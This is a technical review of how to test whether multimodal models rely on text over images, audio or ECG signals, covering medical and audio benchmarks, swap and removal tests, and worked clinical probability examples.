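**Replacing the image.** Accuracy fell when Gu and colleagues swapped in images that supported a distractor. One of their examples suggests a possible cause beyond those discussed earlier, which is that some new images may not have clearly shown the intended condition. The original answer was Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal. When the researchers substituted an image meant to show a cerebral aneurysm, all five models chose Paget disease, a bone disorder. None kept the original answer, so they were not repeating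 a learned association. The researchers found the new images through Google Image Search and reviewed each by hand, but this one is worth checking again because every model gave the same unexpected answer.

**Auditing the reasoning.** On about 100 questions from NEJM and VQA-RAD, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini, which gained 2 to 5 points. Gu and colleagues also read the models' explanations. Some described features that were not in the image but still reached the right answer, and others started from a misreading and built on it. They give examples of these failures but don't report how common they are.

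Gu and colleagues combine five of the tests into one robustness score, but the separate results are more useful. The combined score is hard to interpret because a model can lose points both for depending on images and for doing better than chance without them. The score goes down if accuracy drops when the image is removed from the full benchmarks, and also if the model stays above chance without the image on the 175 questions.

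### Text that contradicts the image and text that is irrelevant

Text that contradicts the image shows which input a model follows, but following the text is not always a mistake. A radiologist's report may be more reliable than a model's reading of a small image, and misleading clinical notes raise the same problem. Lee and colleagues found that the order of the two inputs can also determine which one a model follows.

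*Moground* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by adding text that is irrelevant to the question. In one item, a painting shows a ship, and the question asks the color of the flag on its mast. The added caption discusses scenes from Greek mythology but does not mention the flag. A model that answers correctly from the painting alone has no good reason to change its answer when it receives the caption.

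The distraction rate is the share of a model's correct image-only answers that become wrong once the caption is added. Across seven open models, it ranged from 3.4% for InternVL3-8B to 13.6% for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The average across models was 6.8% for photographs, 10.5% for radiology images and 11.3% for charts. The rate always fell when the caption was replaced by a different caption of the same length, by its own words in random order, or by filler, so the caption's content matters, not just the extra length.

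The distraction rate counts only right answers that become wrong. A caption can also turn wrong answers into right ones, so a distraction rate of 10% does not mean that accuracy fell by 10%.

Distraction also depends on how well a model perceives the image. When Zhou and colleagues reduced the resolution of the images, accuracy from the image alone fell and distraction rose. They also measured how far the correct option was ahead of the highest-scoring wrong one before they added the caption, and this margin predicted which answers would change with an AUC of 0.87. Irrelevant text thus mostly overturns answers that were already uncertain, and improving a model's vision might reduce distraction as much as training it to ignore irrelevant text.

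Text does not always distract models more than images do. Zhou and colleagues also paired harder reading questions with irrelevant images. Two Qwen2.5-VL models changed more answers because of irrelevant text than because of irrelevant images, but four other models did the reverse. For the seventh model, the difference was too small to tell. In general, models were distracted more when answering from the type of input they read less accurately.

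A smaller set has 125 captions that a person wrote to steer models toward a wrong option without revealing the right one. The seven open models had an average distraction rate of 27.4% on this set, compared with 9.1% for Gemini 3.5 Flash (roughly 10 questions) and 11.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 (roughly 14). The captions misled the two newer models less often, but the set is too small to rank those two against each other.

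The captions in these tests contain no false answer to the question, so these are not conflict tests. To create one, an evaluator could adapt the captions that Zhou and colleagues used in training. A language model with access to the image changed only the detail the question asked about, so that the caption supported the wrong option most easily confused with the right one. The flag caption might then say that the flag is red. Because the rest of the caption stays the same, any change in the answer is easier to attribute to the false detail.

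### Confirming that the edited item has one correct answer

An edit can make two options correct, or none. Suppose a question asks what a chest X-ray shows and the correct answer is "pleural effusion". If a replaced distractor says "fluid in the chest", a model that chooses it has read the image correctly but loses the point. These checks catch most such errors:

1. For a yes-or-no question, write down the correct answer for an image with the finding and for one without it. A question and its negation should have opposite answers in both cases.
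2. Have a qualified reviewer look at the image and judge each option true or false without seeing the answer key. Exactly one option should be true. Asking only for the best option can hide a second correct one.
3. Confirm from the image or a full report that an absent finding really is absent. A caption may leave out a finding that is visible.
4. Run the edited items without the image to check for new cues.
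5. Review any item on which several models choose the same wrong answer.

A medical researcher and a graduate student checked 1,090 ProbMed questions and their answers and found 97.79% correct. If errors were independent, about 4% of question pairs would contain at least one error, so a model that read every image perfectly would score about 96% on pairs.

Zhou and colleagues automated much of the checking. A language model answered each candidate question with the image alone, the caption alone and both. The researchers kept a question about the image only if the model answered correctly with the image alone and with both, but incorrectly with the caption alone. Filtering removed 74.5% of all candidates, a pool that also included questions written to be answerable only from the caption. Two people then reviewed 250 of the remaining items and found that 97.6% and 96.8% could be answered from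 only the intended input. The seven tested models scored at chance on the image questions when they had only the caption.

The filter has two weaknesses. It removes questions on which the caption misled the checking model, so the remaining captions may be less distracting than ordinary ones. It also can't confirm that the other options are wrong, because the model only has to choose the intended one, so in the second check a person judges every option.

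Automatic checks can also discard good items. For the harder questions, a language model rejected 9.6% of the added captions because they seemed to reveal or contradict an answer. In two human reviews, only 36% and 22% of the sampled rejects revealed the answer, and the reviewers found just one such caption among those the model had kept. Losing usable items matters little when captions are plentiful, but when medical images are scarce, it is better to have a specialist review the rejected items before deleting them.

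## Clinical questions whose text is informative

Tests that edit the question or its options usually count an answer based on the text as a failure. For clinical cases this would often be wrong, because a good doctor uses the patient's history. *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* (Castillo, Steffens and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 20 studies and concluded that clinical information makes radiology reports more accurate. In one study, eight readers interpreted 109 X-rays with and without the history, and their average AUC was 0.84 with it and 0.75 without. In another, nine readers of children's X-rays did better when they learned the history before looking at the image rather than afterwards, so a history may also help people notice findings.

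A high text-only score on a clinical case is a fault only if it comes from cues that would not help with patients outside the benchmark, such as an unusually long answer option. Knowing that a patient recently had surgery would help, because surgery makes a blood clot more likely in any hospital.

### A worked case: a suspected clot in the lung

Suppose a patient is short of breath and the doctor suspects a pulmonary embolism, a clot blocking an artery in the lung. The history gives a starting probability, and a CT scan changes it:

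odds after the scan = odds from the history × L,

where L is the probability of the scan result in patients with a clot divided by its probability in patients without one. Stein, Fowler and colleagues (2006), in *Multidetector Computed Tomography for Acute Pulmonary Embolism*, found that CT detected 83% of clots and was negative in 96% of patients without one. L is therefore 0.83/0.04 = 21 for a positive scan and 0.17/0.96 = 0.18 for a negative one.

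A positive scan is also more reliable for clots in larger arteries. According to Wiki Journal Club's trial summary, *PIOPED II*, a positive scan was right 97% of the time for a clot in a main or lobar artery, 68% for a smaller (segmental) artery and 25% for the smallest (subsegmental) branches. The table uses these figures to calculate L, and then the probability of a clot for two patients with different histories.

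| CT result | L | History suggests 6% | History suggests 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clot in a main or lobar artery | 109 | 87% | over 99% |
| Clot in a segmental artery | 7.2 | 31% | 97% |
| Clot in a subsegmental branch | 1.1 | 7% | 82% |
| No clot | 0.18 | 1% | 41% |

The calculation assumes that the scan is equally accurate whatever the history, and it fits the trial reasonably well. It gives the first patient a 57% chance of a clot after any positive scan, and in the trial 58% of positive scans were correct when the clinical probability was low.

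Stein and colleagues concluded that patients need more tests when the history suggests an 80% chance of a clot but the scan shows none. A competent reader should therefore answer neither Yes nor No, but a benchmark that accepts only those two answers cannot give credit for this. If the history suggests a 6% chance and the scan seems to show a clot in a tiny branch, the reader should give the history more weight than the scan. Only a clot in a large artery makes the diagnosis likely for both patients.

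A model may therefore use the text to inform its answer, and to settle it when the image is ambiguous, but it should not let the text override decisive image evidence. Image evidence is decisive here if a competent reader would reach the same answer with any plausible history.

A case in *Diagnostic Performance of a Locally Deployed Vision Language Model* comes close to a clear violation. A 15-year-old boy with a history of injury had a bone cancer and a fracture caused by it, and his MRI showed a mass about 13 cm long. In this and the three other tumor cases with a history of injury, the models almost always ranked a fracture or another injury first. The models' input was smartphone photographs of the scans, which may have hidden some detail, but a mass that large should have changed the diagnosis.

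### Accuracy that rises with the text

*Multimodal Foundation Models Exploit Text to Make Medical Image Predictions* (Buckley, Diao and colleagues, 2023) tested early vision-language models on 1,014 NEJM cases, made up of 945 multiple-choice questions with five options and 69 long case records. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4V Turbo scored 63% with the image and text, 48% with the text alone and 37% with the image alone.

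Accuracy rose with the length of the text. The full input did no better than the image alone on the shortest questions, such as "What is the diagnosis?", and no better than the text alone on the longest. Adding images to the case records did not improve the answers and sometimes made them worse. More recently, *A Comparative Assessment of ChatGPT, Gemini, and DeepSeek Accuracy* reported that brief histories raised DeepSeek's accuracy on 138 textbook cases from 30% to 75%.

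All of this is consistent with the criterion, since doctors also gain less from an image when the history has nearly settled the diagnosis. In a second, more relevant experiment, Buckley and colleagues took the 348 questions that GPT-4V Turbo had answered correctly from the image alone and added a sentence in which an "esteemed colleague" suggested a wrong option. Accuracy fell from 100% to 27%, and the model chose the colleague's suggestion 68% of the time. When they instead added an invented patient history that pointed to a wrong disease, accuracy fell to 6.8%.

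Some of the 348 original answers were probably lucky guesses. Correcting the model's 37% accuracy for chance suggests that it read about 21% of the images and guessed another 16% correctly. About four in ten of the 348 answers would then be guesses, which a colleague's opinion can reasonably outweigh. The model would have read the image in the other six in ten, but only 27% of its responses were right. By this rough estimate, it abandoned a correct reading in at least 30% of the 348 cases.

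In one published example, the model rejected all four wrong suggestions from a colleague about a hairy, pigmented patch of skin and correctly called it a Becker's nevus. In another, a chest X-ray of a man with a collapsed lung after a car crash, it accepted all four. It reported a widened area around the heart when the colleague suggested a torn aorta, and a disrupted diaphragm when the colleague suggested a ruptured one.

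### Swapping the text instead of the image

*Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2026) tested models on deciding whether a chest X-ray was normal or abnormal. Half of the 1,000 cases were abnormal, and each X-ray came with a text about the patient. The researchers removed either the X-ray or the text, or replaced it with one from a patient with the opposite label. The table gives accuracy in percent.

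| Model | Both | Text only | Image only | Text replaced | Image replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 83 | 83 | 67 | 18 | 82 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83 | 83 | 68 | 17 | 82 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 81 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 78 | 78 | 50 | 20 | 78 |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored the same with the text alone as with the full input, so the X-ray added nothing to their overall accuracy.

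The last two columns use different answer keys. When the text was replaced, the correct answer was the X-ray's label. When the X-ray was replaced, the correct answer was still the original label, which now matched only the text. Both changes pair an X-ray with a text that contradicts it, so the two scores should add up to about 100%, and they do. Restrepo and colleagues describe the models as more robust to changes in the image, but a model that answered from the new X-ray would have scored low in the last column. In both columns, GPT-5's answers matched the text about 82% of the time.

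Whether that was a mistake depends on what the text was. The paper calls it a clinical history in some places and a radiology report in others. *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues, 2025) used the same method on the same dataset and described the text as radiology reports. A report records what a radiologist saw in the image, so a model that follows it is relying on a radiologist's reading rather than on background information. If the text was a report, the high text-only scores are also less surprising, because the dataset's labels come from the reports.

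GPT-5 was right 83% of the time from the text and 67% from the X-ray. If those errors are independent, the text is right in

(0.83 × 0.33) / (0.83 × 0.33 + 0.17 × 0.67) = 71%

of the cases where the two disagree. A model that doesn't know someone has switched the text should therefore follow it when it has to choose. For Qwen2-VL and LLaVA-1.5, which were at chance with the X-ray alone, the text was the only useful input.

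Restrepo and colleagues also told the models to give the image priority over the text. This made no meaningful difference, which is harder to excuse than the previous result. When the image and text don't match, the best response would be to point that out, but the prompts allowed only Yes or No. *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (2025) tested whether models notice such mismatches. Claude 3.5 did best, catching 35.0%, while GPT-4o caught 8.8%, though both models are now old.

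The two leading models, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, were much better than LLaVA-1.5 at ignoring irrelevant text. Restrepo and colleagues added up to five invented reports of earlier scans, such as a knee X-ray and a brain MRI, whose findings were normal if the current X-ray was abnormal and abnormal if it was normal. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%, while LLaVA-1.5's fell from 79% to 66%. But the prompt still included the text for the current X-ray, so the two leading models' stable scores don't show that they were using the image.

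### A Polish specialist exam

In *Polish Medical Visual Question Answering*, Pokrywka, Grzybowski and colleagues (2026) tested models on 286 questions with images from the exams that Polish doctors and dentists take to become specialists. The models received each five-option question in four versions: the options alone, the options with the question text, the options with the image, and all three together.

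All but one family of models did worse without the question than without the image, and Pokrywka and colleagues conclude that models rely more on text than on visual evidence. This comparison is weak because removing the question also removes the task. A scan and five statements don't indicate whether the model should pick the true statement or the false one. The prompt for this version also said that the models had only the answer options, even though an image was attached.

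The researchers also sorted the questions by how much the image matters. In 146 questions, the text was sufficient or gave clinical information to combine with the image. In the other 140, the answer depended mainly on the image. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | Informative text, no image | Informative text, with image | Mainly image, no image | Mainly image, with image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
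| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80.8 | 84.3 | 54.3 | 73.6 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 76.7 | 76.0 | 45.0 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 68.5 | 74.0 | 36.4 | 47.1 |

With images, GPT-5.6 Sol answered five more questions correctly in the first group and 27 more in the second, so it clearly used images when the text left more to find out. Its score without images is more suspicious in the second group (54.3%) than in the first (80.8%), even though it is lower. Much of the 80.8% may come from legitimate clinical reasoning. The text of the second group's questions contains almost no separate clinical information, yet the model scored far above the 20% expected from guessing.

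One published question suggests how a model can answer from the text alone. It shows a head CT scan and asks which statement about the condition is false. Four of the five options describe bleeding between the skull and the brain's outer covering, and the fifth describes the usual cause of a different kind of bleed. A model can pick the odd one out without the scan. This takes medical knowledge, but it is still a shortcut, because a doctor diagnosing a real patient isn't given four correct statements about the diagnosis.

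### Models that resist misleading text

*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model can base its answers on the image. The researchers trained their model, Neuro-VL, on nearly a million brain and head scans. Some training questions were paired with the wrong patient's scan, and the correct response was to reject the false assumption and describe what the scan showed. The researchers tested the model on 320 normal scans and on 246 MRI studies showing a brain tumor or a stroke. The table gives the percentage of acceptable answers.

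| Scan and prompt | Neuro-VL | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, neutral request | 96.1 | 87.7 |
| Normal, request assumes an abnormality | 95.6 | 64.1 |
| Normal, request also gives its location | 97.3 | 51.4 |
| Tumor or stroke, request gives the right diagnosis | 95.1 | 99.6 |
| Tumor or stroke, request gives a wrong diagnosis | 90.2 | 44.5 |
| Tumor or stroke, misleading clinical background | 86.6–95.9 | 70.3–86.2 |

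Experts had marked the tumors and strokes on these scans, so the images probably came closer to settling the diagnosis than those in the X-ray study. GPT-5.4's score of 99.6% is not good evidence that it read the scans, since it could have repeated the diagnosis in the prompt. In at most 44.5% of cases, it was right both when the prompt gave the correct diagnosis and when it gave a wrong one. Neuro-VL was right both times in at least 85.3% of cases, and it wasn't contradicting every suggestion, since it usually agreed with the correct ones.

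GPT-5.4 also resisted misleading background, such as symptoms that pointed to the wrong answer, much more often than it resisted a wrong diagnosis in the request. The effect of misleading text therefore depends on its form, and testing only with a confident wrong diagnosis would exaggerate the problem. The comparison favors Neuro-VL, because the group that designed the tests also trained that model to correct false assumptions.

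### Comparing models with doctors

Informative text can make a model look better than doctors at reading images when the model is mainly better at using the text. On the NEJM questions, GPT-4V Turbo outscored the people who had answered them by 5 points for cases published before 2018, 28 points for cases from 2018 to April 2023 and 40 points for the 35 newest. The newer questions have more text, and Buckley and colleagues found that more text raises the model's score.

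The Polish study includes a useful control, exam questions that never had images. On the questions for which doctors' answers were available, doctors scored 69.8% on text questions and 70.1% on image questions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86.7% and 77.8%, so it led by about 17 points on text questions but only 8 on image questions. Without the images, it scored 67.8% on the full set of image questions, slightly below the doctors' result with images. The model therefore outscored doctors on image questions, but most of its score did not require the images.

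A fair comparison also needs the doctors' scores without the image, which neither study has. Buckley and colleagues say that people did not benefit from informative text, but they compared different questions rather than the same questions with and without the text. The longer questions may have been harder, and most of the studies in Castillo and colleagues' review suggest that people do benefit. Doctors can also be misled. In one of those studies, reports became less accurate in three of five cases where the clinical information was wrong. A model that follows a false history should therefore be compared with a doctor who receives the same false history, just as Lotfinia and colleagues gave radiologists the same altered X-rays as the models.

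Evaluators can also choose cases in which the history does not reveal the answer. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used notes from earlier hospital stays to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray. They paired patients with and without the finding whose estimated probabilities were almost the same. Image-only classifiers did worse on these pairs than on the full test set. The classifiers may have been picking up the patient's background from the X-ray, or the X-rays of high-risk patients may be harder to tell apart.

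The same pairs could be used to compare doctors with vision-language models. Both would receive the history and the X-ray, and the evaluator would count how often each got both patients in a pair right. A text-only run is still necessary, because a strong language model may find clues in the notes that the matching did not remove. Doctors and models should also be able to ask for another test, since that is the correct answer for some patients.

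## Audio, heart recordings and other signals

Models that answer questions about sound or medical signals usually have the same design as vision-language models, with a recording in place of the image. They can therefore also answer from the text alone, and the same tests apply. Some details change, such as what counts as a missing recording.

### Silence and flat lines

A silent clip is still an input, as a gray image is, and a model can lose points for interpreting it correctly. The right answer to "Is anyone speaking?" is No for a silent clip, even if the original recording contains speech. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity, a flat line can mean that the heart has stopped or that an electrode has come loose. Zeros aren't neutral in other signals either. In motion data, for example, they put every joint of the body in the same place.

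As with images, the best default is to leave the recording out. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this rather than replacing it with silence, because earlier work found that silence changes models' outputs regardless of the task. If the software requires a recording, the evaluator should try several replacements and report each result separately.

### Three conditions for audio models

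Foo and colleagues tested eight audio models on multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. They ran each question in three conditions:

- **Original language model:** the text-only model from which developers built the audio model, before any audio training.
- **No sound:** the audio model with only the text.
- **Full audio:** the audio model with the text and the recording.

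The difference between the first two conditions shows how audio training changed the model's answers from text, and the difference between the last two shows what the recording added. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The uncorrected ratio, called the text-prior rate, is the no-sound score divided by the full-audio score. The last column gives this ratio after the correction for chance used earlier for images.

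| Benchmark | Chance | Original language model | No sound | Full audio | Uncorrected ratio | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 25.0 | 37.4 | 44.6 | 68.6 | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| MMAR | 25.0 | 30.4 | 34.2 | 56.5 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| MMAU-Pro | 25.9 | 29.5 | 36.0 | 50.0 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

The models kept 60% to 72% of their accuracy without sound, but less than half after the correction for chance. The corrected ratio of 0.29 for MMAR may still be too high. *Robustness Assessment of Large Audio Language Models in Multiple-choice Evaluation* (López, Kesiraju and Luque, 2025) puts chance at 33.0% for its version of that benchmark, partly because 17.1% of the questions have only two options. With that figure, the corrected ratio is 0.05, so the text would hardly help.

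Without sound, most audio models did better than the language models they were built from, and Foo and colleagues suggest that audio training strengthens the text prior. Audio Flamingo 3 gained 15.4 points over its original language model on MMAU and 12.9 on MMAU-Pro, but lost 2.2 on MMAR. Better general reasoning should have helped on all three, so Audio Flamingo 3 may have learned patterns particular to questions like those in the first two. One original language model scored 20.0% on MMAU-Pro, below chance, which suggests that it refused some questions or gave unusable answers. This may account for some of the average gain.

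The researchers also cut each recording into two to five equal pieces and tested every piece separately. Among questions that a model answered correctly with the full recording but not without it, only 3.0% to 4.2% needed the whole recording, meaning the model failed on every piece. This test overstates how often a short piece is enough, because each piece gives the model another chance to guess. With four options, random guesses on five pieces would get at least one right 76% of the time.

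Average accuracy on the pieces avoids this problem. On MMAU's music questions, models scored 47.1% without sound, 64.6% with half the recording and 65.9% with all of it, so half the recording gave 93% of the accuracy gain from the full one. For speech, half gave 65% of the gain. An evaluator who shortens recordings to save time could therefore underestimate how much a model uses speech.

### Rewording the options of audio questions

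López and colleagues gave three text-only models the questions and answer options from similar benchmarks. The best, Gemma-3-27B, scored 48.3% on MMAU, 22.6 points above chance and higher than three older audio models that received the recordings. On MMAR, the other two text-only models scored slightly below chance, which is further evidence that its questions are harder to answer from the text alone.

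They then tested four audio models, keeping the recordings fixed. Two language models reworded the questions, the distractors or the correct answers, producing six new versions of each. A manual check of 620 samples found no changes in meaning. The table shows average accuracy on MMAU, in percent, across the original and the six new versions.

| Model | Original | Questions reworded | Distractors reworded | Correct answers reworded |
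|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 2 | 62.7 | 62.3 | 42.7 | 70.1 |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 71.1 | 68.9 | 54.5 | 77.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 73.3 | 73.1 | 58.8 | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 68.2 | 66.5 | 58.9 | 64.9 |

Rewording the questions hardly changed accuracy. Rewording the distractors lowered it for every model, and rewording the correct answers raised it for three of the four. These three models seem to have favored whichever options had been reworded.

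López and colleagues suspect that the models prefer longer options, since rewording increased the average option from 4.3 words to 6.1. Their main evidence is that the models chose the longest option 43% to 52% of the time, but that option was correct 45% of the time anyway. It is more useful to calculate from their numbers how often each model chose the longest option when that option was wrong. This was 37% for Audio Flamingo 2, 29% for Kimi-Audio, 28% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 16% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Ranking the models by how much accuracy they lost to reworded distractors gives the same order.

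That supports the length explanation, although there are only four models and the two measures may share some answers. Style is another possible explanation, because an option reworded by a language model may stand out among options left unchanged. To separate the effects of length and style, an evaluator could reword every option while keeping its original length.

The order of the options mattered too. Kimi-Audio averaged 63.8% over all 24 possible orders but scored 71.1% in the published order, the highest of the 24. Its training data may have included similar questions in that order. López and colleagues recommend randomly mixing all the changes and counting a question as correct only if the model gets every version right. Audio Flamingo 3 averaged 69.7% on the mixed versions but answered only 45% of the questions correctly in every version.

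### Medical sounds

*MedMosaic* (Rajgarhia, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 46,701 questions about medical conversations, coughs, heart sounds and lung sounds. Most questions have ten options, so chance is about 10%. Removing the audio lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score by 22.4 points and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's by 12.0, and the researchers conclude that the benchmark is not trivially solvable from text. However, Audio Flamingo 3 lost only 3.1 points.

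The average hides large differences between categories. The table gives the scores for some of them in percent.

| Category | Questions | Gemini, with audio | Gemini, no audio | Qwen, with audio | Qwen, no audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 46,701 | 60.5 | 38.1 | 42.8 | 30.8 |
| Short speech recordings | 11,754 | 66.6 | 30.4 | 52.7 | 11.5 |
| Coughs | 3,882 | 52.8 | 32.3 | 48.4 | 46.1 |
| Heart sounds | 9,729 | 47.2 | 51.2 | 33.8 | 42.5 |
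| Lung sounds | 585 | 51.6 | 43.9 | 36.6 | 63.3 |
| Question spoken aloud | 1,812 | 52.7 | 9.9 | 29.9 | 0.0 |

Both models needed the audio for speech but did better on heart sounds without it. On lung sounds, Qwen scored higher without audio than any of the 13 models in the main comparison scored with it. MedMosaic is therefore a reasonable test of whether a model uses the audio in medical speech questions, but not of whether it can interpret heart sounds. In the last category, the recording contains the question, so removing the audio also removes the task. Those results belong in a separate row, outside the blind average.

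One published question shows how the text can give an answer away. It asks what the patient's "vocal pauses" reveal about their medical history. Only one of the ten options mentions pauses. That option describes uncertain recall, while the other nine describe confident or accurate recall.

Errors in the answer key may also lower the scores with audio. Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and answers. Two healthcare professionals reviewed 145 of them, accepting 72.4% unchanged, asking for minor revisions to 22.8% and rejecting 4.8%.

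### Swapping the sound

Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, tested whether models can match music to a description. For each of 400 recordings, they wrote a correct caption and made a wrong one by swapping one property between two instruments. For example, "a distorted guitar and a clean piano" became "a clean guitar and a distorted piano". Other captions described which instrument played the melody or which entered first.

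Qwen2-Audio chose the correct caption 64.4% of the time without the music and 68.1% with it, compared with 50% for guessing. The correct caption is often the more typical one. For example, guitars are distorted more often than pianos. The two scores are not perfectly comparable, because the model saw both captions together in the text-only test but judged them one at a time when it had the music.

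The music seemed to help most on the question of which instrument entered first, where accuracy rose from 57.3% to 69.0%. Cheng and Lerch then divided these caption pairs by whether Qwen2-Audio's text-only choice had been right. With the music, the model scored 92% where that choice had been right and 38% where it had been wrong. A model that relied on the music should have scored about the same on both groups, but Qwen2-Audio mostly kept its text-only choice.

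They confirmed this with an audio version of the image swap. They took songs whose instruments were recorded on separate tracks and made two mixes of each song, delaying a different instrument by five seconds in each mix. "The guitar enters before the piano" is correct for one mix and wrong for the other, so a model that judges by the caption alone scores exactly 50%. Qwen2-Audio scored 53.7% on 300 such pairs (95% interval 49.7% to 57.6%). The songs and the editing differ from those in the main test, which may explain part of the fall from 69.0%, but the result is not good evidence that the model can hear which instrument starts first.

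This design suits audio well because producers often keep instruments, voices and background sounds on separate tracks. An evaluator can change one element and leave the rest of the recording intact, which is harder to do with a photograph.

### Questions built from ECG labels

ECG datasets often come with expert labels, so questions are easy to generate automatically. *ECG-QA* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) contains 414,348 questions about 16,054 ECGs, generated from 70 templates. One template is "Does this ECG show symptoms of [finding]?", and a program fills in the finding and takes the answer from the labels. ChatGPT drafted 20 paraphrases of each template. The researchers edited these, then used seven for training and validation and three others for the test, so a model cannot succeed by memorizing whole sentences.

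Paraphrasing does not remove the main shortcut, however, because every paraphrase still names the finding, and some findings are rarer than others. For a typical yes-or-no question, the test set contains 20 ECGs with the finding and 40 without it. For rare findings, there can be up to five times as many ECGs without the finding as with it. The best guess is nearly always No, and the name of the finding hints at how likely that guess is to be right.

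A model trained on only the questions scored 67.7% on yes-or-no questions about a single ECG, the same as always giving the most common answer. Its AUC was 0.63, above the 0.5 expected by chance, so it had learned something from the questions. This did not raise its accuracy because knowing that one finding is rarer than another does not help when No is the best guess for both. The best model with both the question and the ECG reached 74.6% accuracy, only 6.9 points above the constant answer, and an AUC of 0.76. Evaluators who report only accuracy would miss what the model learned from the questions and would also have trouble judging how much the ECG helps.

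The same dataset could support better tests. It has ECGs with and without each finding, so an evaluator can run the label-matched swaps from the X-ray audit. Some questions ask about a single lead, one of the 12 electrical views in the recording. For these questions, up to half of the ECGs that lack the finding in that lead show it in another, and those ECGs make especially good swaps. An evaluator could also measure how often answers flip by asking about the same ECG with all three test paraphrases. The published results don't measure this because they use one randomly chosen wording per question.

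### Removing the ECG

In *ELF*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a set of simple ECG models on ECG-QA-CoT, a later version of this dataset. They tested the most accurate model with four kinds of input. An answer counted as accurate only if it matched the reference exactly.

| Input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question and real ECG | 58.6% |
| Question only | 39.9% |
| Question and zeros | 39.8% |
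| Question and random noise | 37.8% |

In this case, the model's accuracy was almost the same whether the ECG was replaced with zeros or left out. But on BLEU-4, which compares short sequences of words with the reference answer, it scored 8.2 with the question only and 15.6 with noise. An evaluator who used only BLEU-4 would conclude that noise hurt performance much less than leaving out the ECG.

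The real ECG added almost 19 points, so it affected the answers. Han and colleagues caution that this does not show that the model understands ECGs. The model had trained only on normal signals, so part of the drop could come from the unfamiliar input. Swapping in an ECG with the opposite label would provide stronger evidence.

Han and colleagues list nine results from earlier models that received the ECG, and eight are below the question-only score of 39.9%. A ranking on this benchmark could therefore favor a model that has learned the questions well over one that reads ECGs.

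In ECG-QA-CoT, answers can also come from the clinical context, which can mention signal quality, extra heartbeats or a pacemaker. The original dataset has questions about all three, so if an evaluator puts that context in the prompt, the prompt may contain the answer. *ECG-LLM* (2026) avoids this by giving its model only the ECG and the question, but a question-only run is still needed to detect cues in the question itself.

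### Motion data

Divo, Kraus and colleagues (2025) checked their benchmark, *QuAnTS*, for text shortcuts when they released it. It has 150,000 questions about simulated people, each of whom performs four actions in 16 seconds. The data are the positions of 24 joints over time. A typical question is whether one action came before another.

They trained a language model on the questions alone and another on the questions with the joint positions written as numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent for yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. For open questions, it gives a language model's rating of the answers, from 0 to 100.

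| Input | Yes-or-no | Multiple choice | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 64.5 | 33.3 | 20.9 |
| Question and joint positions | 62.9 | 34.0 | 87.6 |
| Question and a text description of the actions | 99.1 | 100.0 | 94.3 |
| People, shown a video | 77.5 | 86.6 | 61.5 |

The question-only results are close to guessing on the multiple-choice questions, which have three options, but not on the yes-or-no questions. Divo and colleagues describe both as close to guessing and conclude that they found no shortcuts. On the yes-or-no questions, a model trained on the joint positions without the questions gave nearly the same answer every time and scored 49.2%, so Yes and No are about equally common. The question-only score was 64.5%, so the wording helps to predict the answer, probably in part because the answer is usually Yes for some types of question and No for others.

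The model used the joint positions well when it wrote its own answers to open questions, where it earned a high rating, but adding them made almost no difference on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. As with the purple banana, a model's failure to use an input in one format does not prove that it cannot use that input.

### Audio and video together

Testing a model that receives both sound and video takes more runs, because the two often contain the same information. Suppose a model scores 40% from the text alone, 70% when it also gets either the sound or the video, and 72% with both. Removing either one lowers the score by only 2 points, but removing both lowers it by 32. An evaluator who removed only one at a time would wrongly conclude that the model answers mostly from the text. Evaluators therefore need to test the model with text alone, text and sound, text and video, and all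 three together.

*Modality Fault Lines* (Kang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measures the contribution of text with a shortcut gap, which is text-only accuracy minus the accuracy of random guessing. Like any blind score, the gap does not show how the model answers when it also receives visual and audio input.

One study damaged the text, video or sound but kept all three present, mainly because removing an input changes the task, so a fall in accuracy may reflect the unfamiliar situation as well as the lost information. It tested 14 models on 273 questions. At the highest severity, muting parts of the sound lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 84.2% to 80.6% and Qwen3-Omni-30B's from 71.2% to 62.0%. Distorting the sound had almost no effect on most of the models.

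Damaging an input tests how well a model copes with poor recordings. If performance drops only slightly, the remaining sound may have been enough, the video may have shown the same event, or the model may have answered from the text. Mild damage can also lower performance more than heavy damage does. When the video was very noisy, all 14 models did worse with mildly damaged text than with heavily damaged text, and Kang and colleagues do not identify the cause.

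They also propose subtracting a model's accuracy with a damaged input from its accuracy with that input missing. Evaluators who have to use silence could do the same calculation with a silent recording as the damaged input. If the result is far from zero, the silence itself is affecting the answers, and the evaluator should not report that run as a test without sound.

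## Reducing reliance on text and testing whether it worked

Developers who find that a model relies too much on text can change its training, change how it chooses words, or check its answers before anyone sees them. But any of these can raise a benchmark score without making the model use the image more, as happened with many of the methods tested on VQA-CP.

### Balancing the training data

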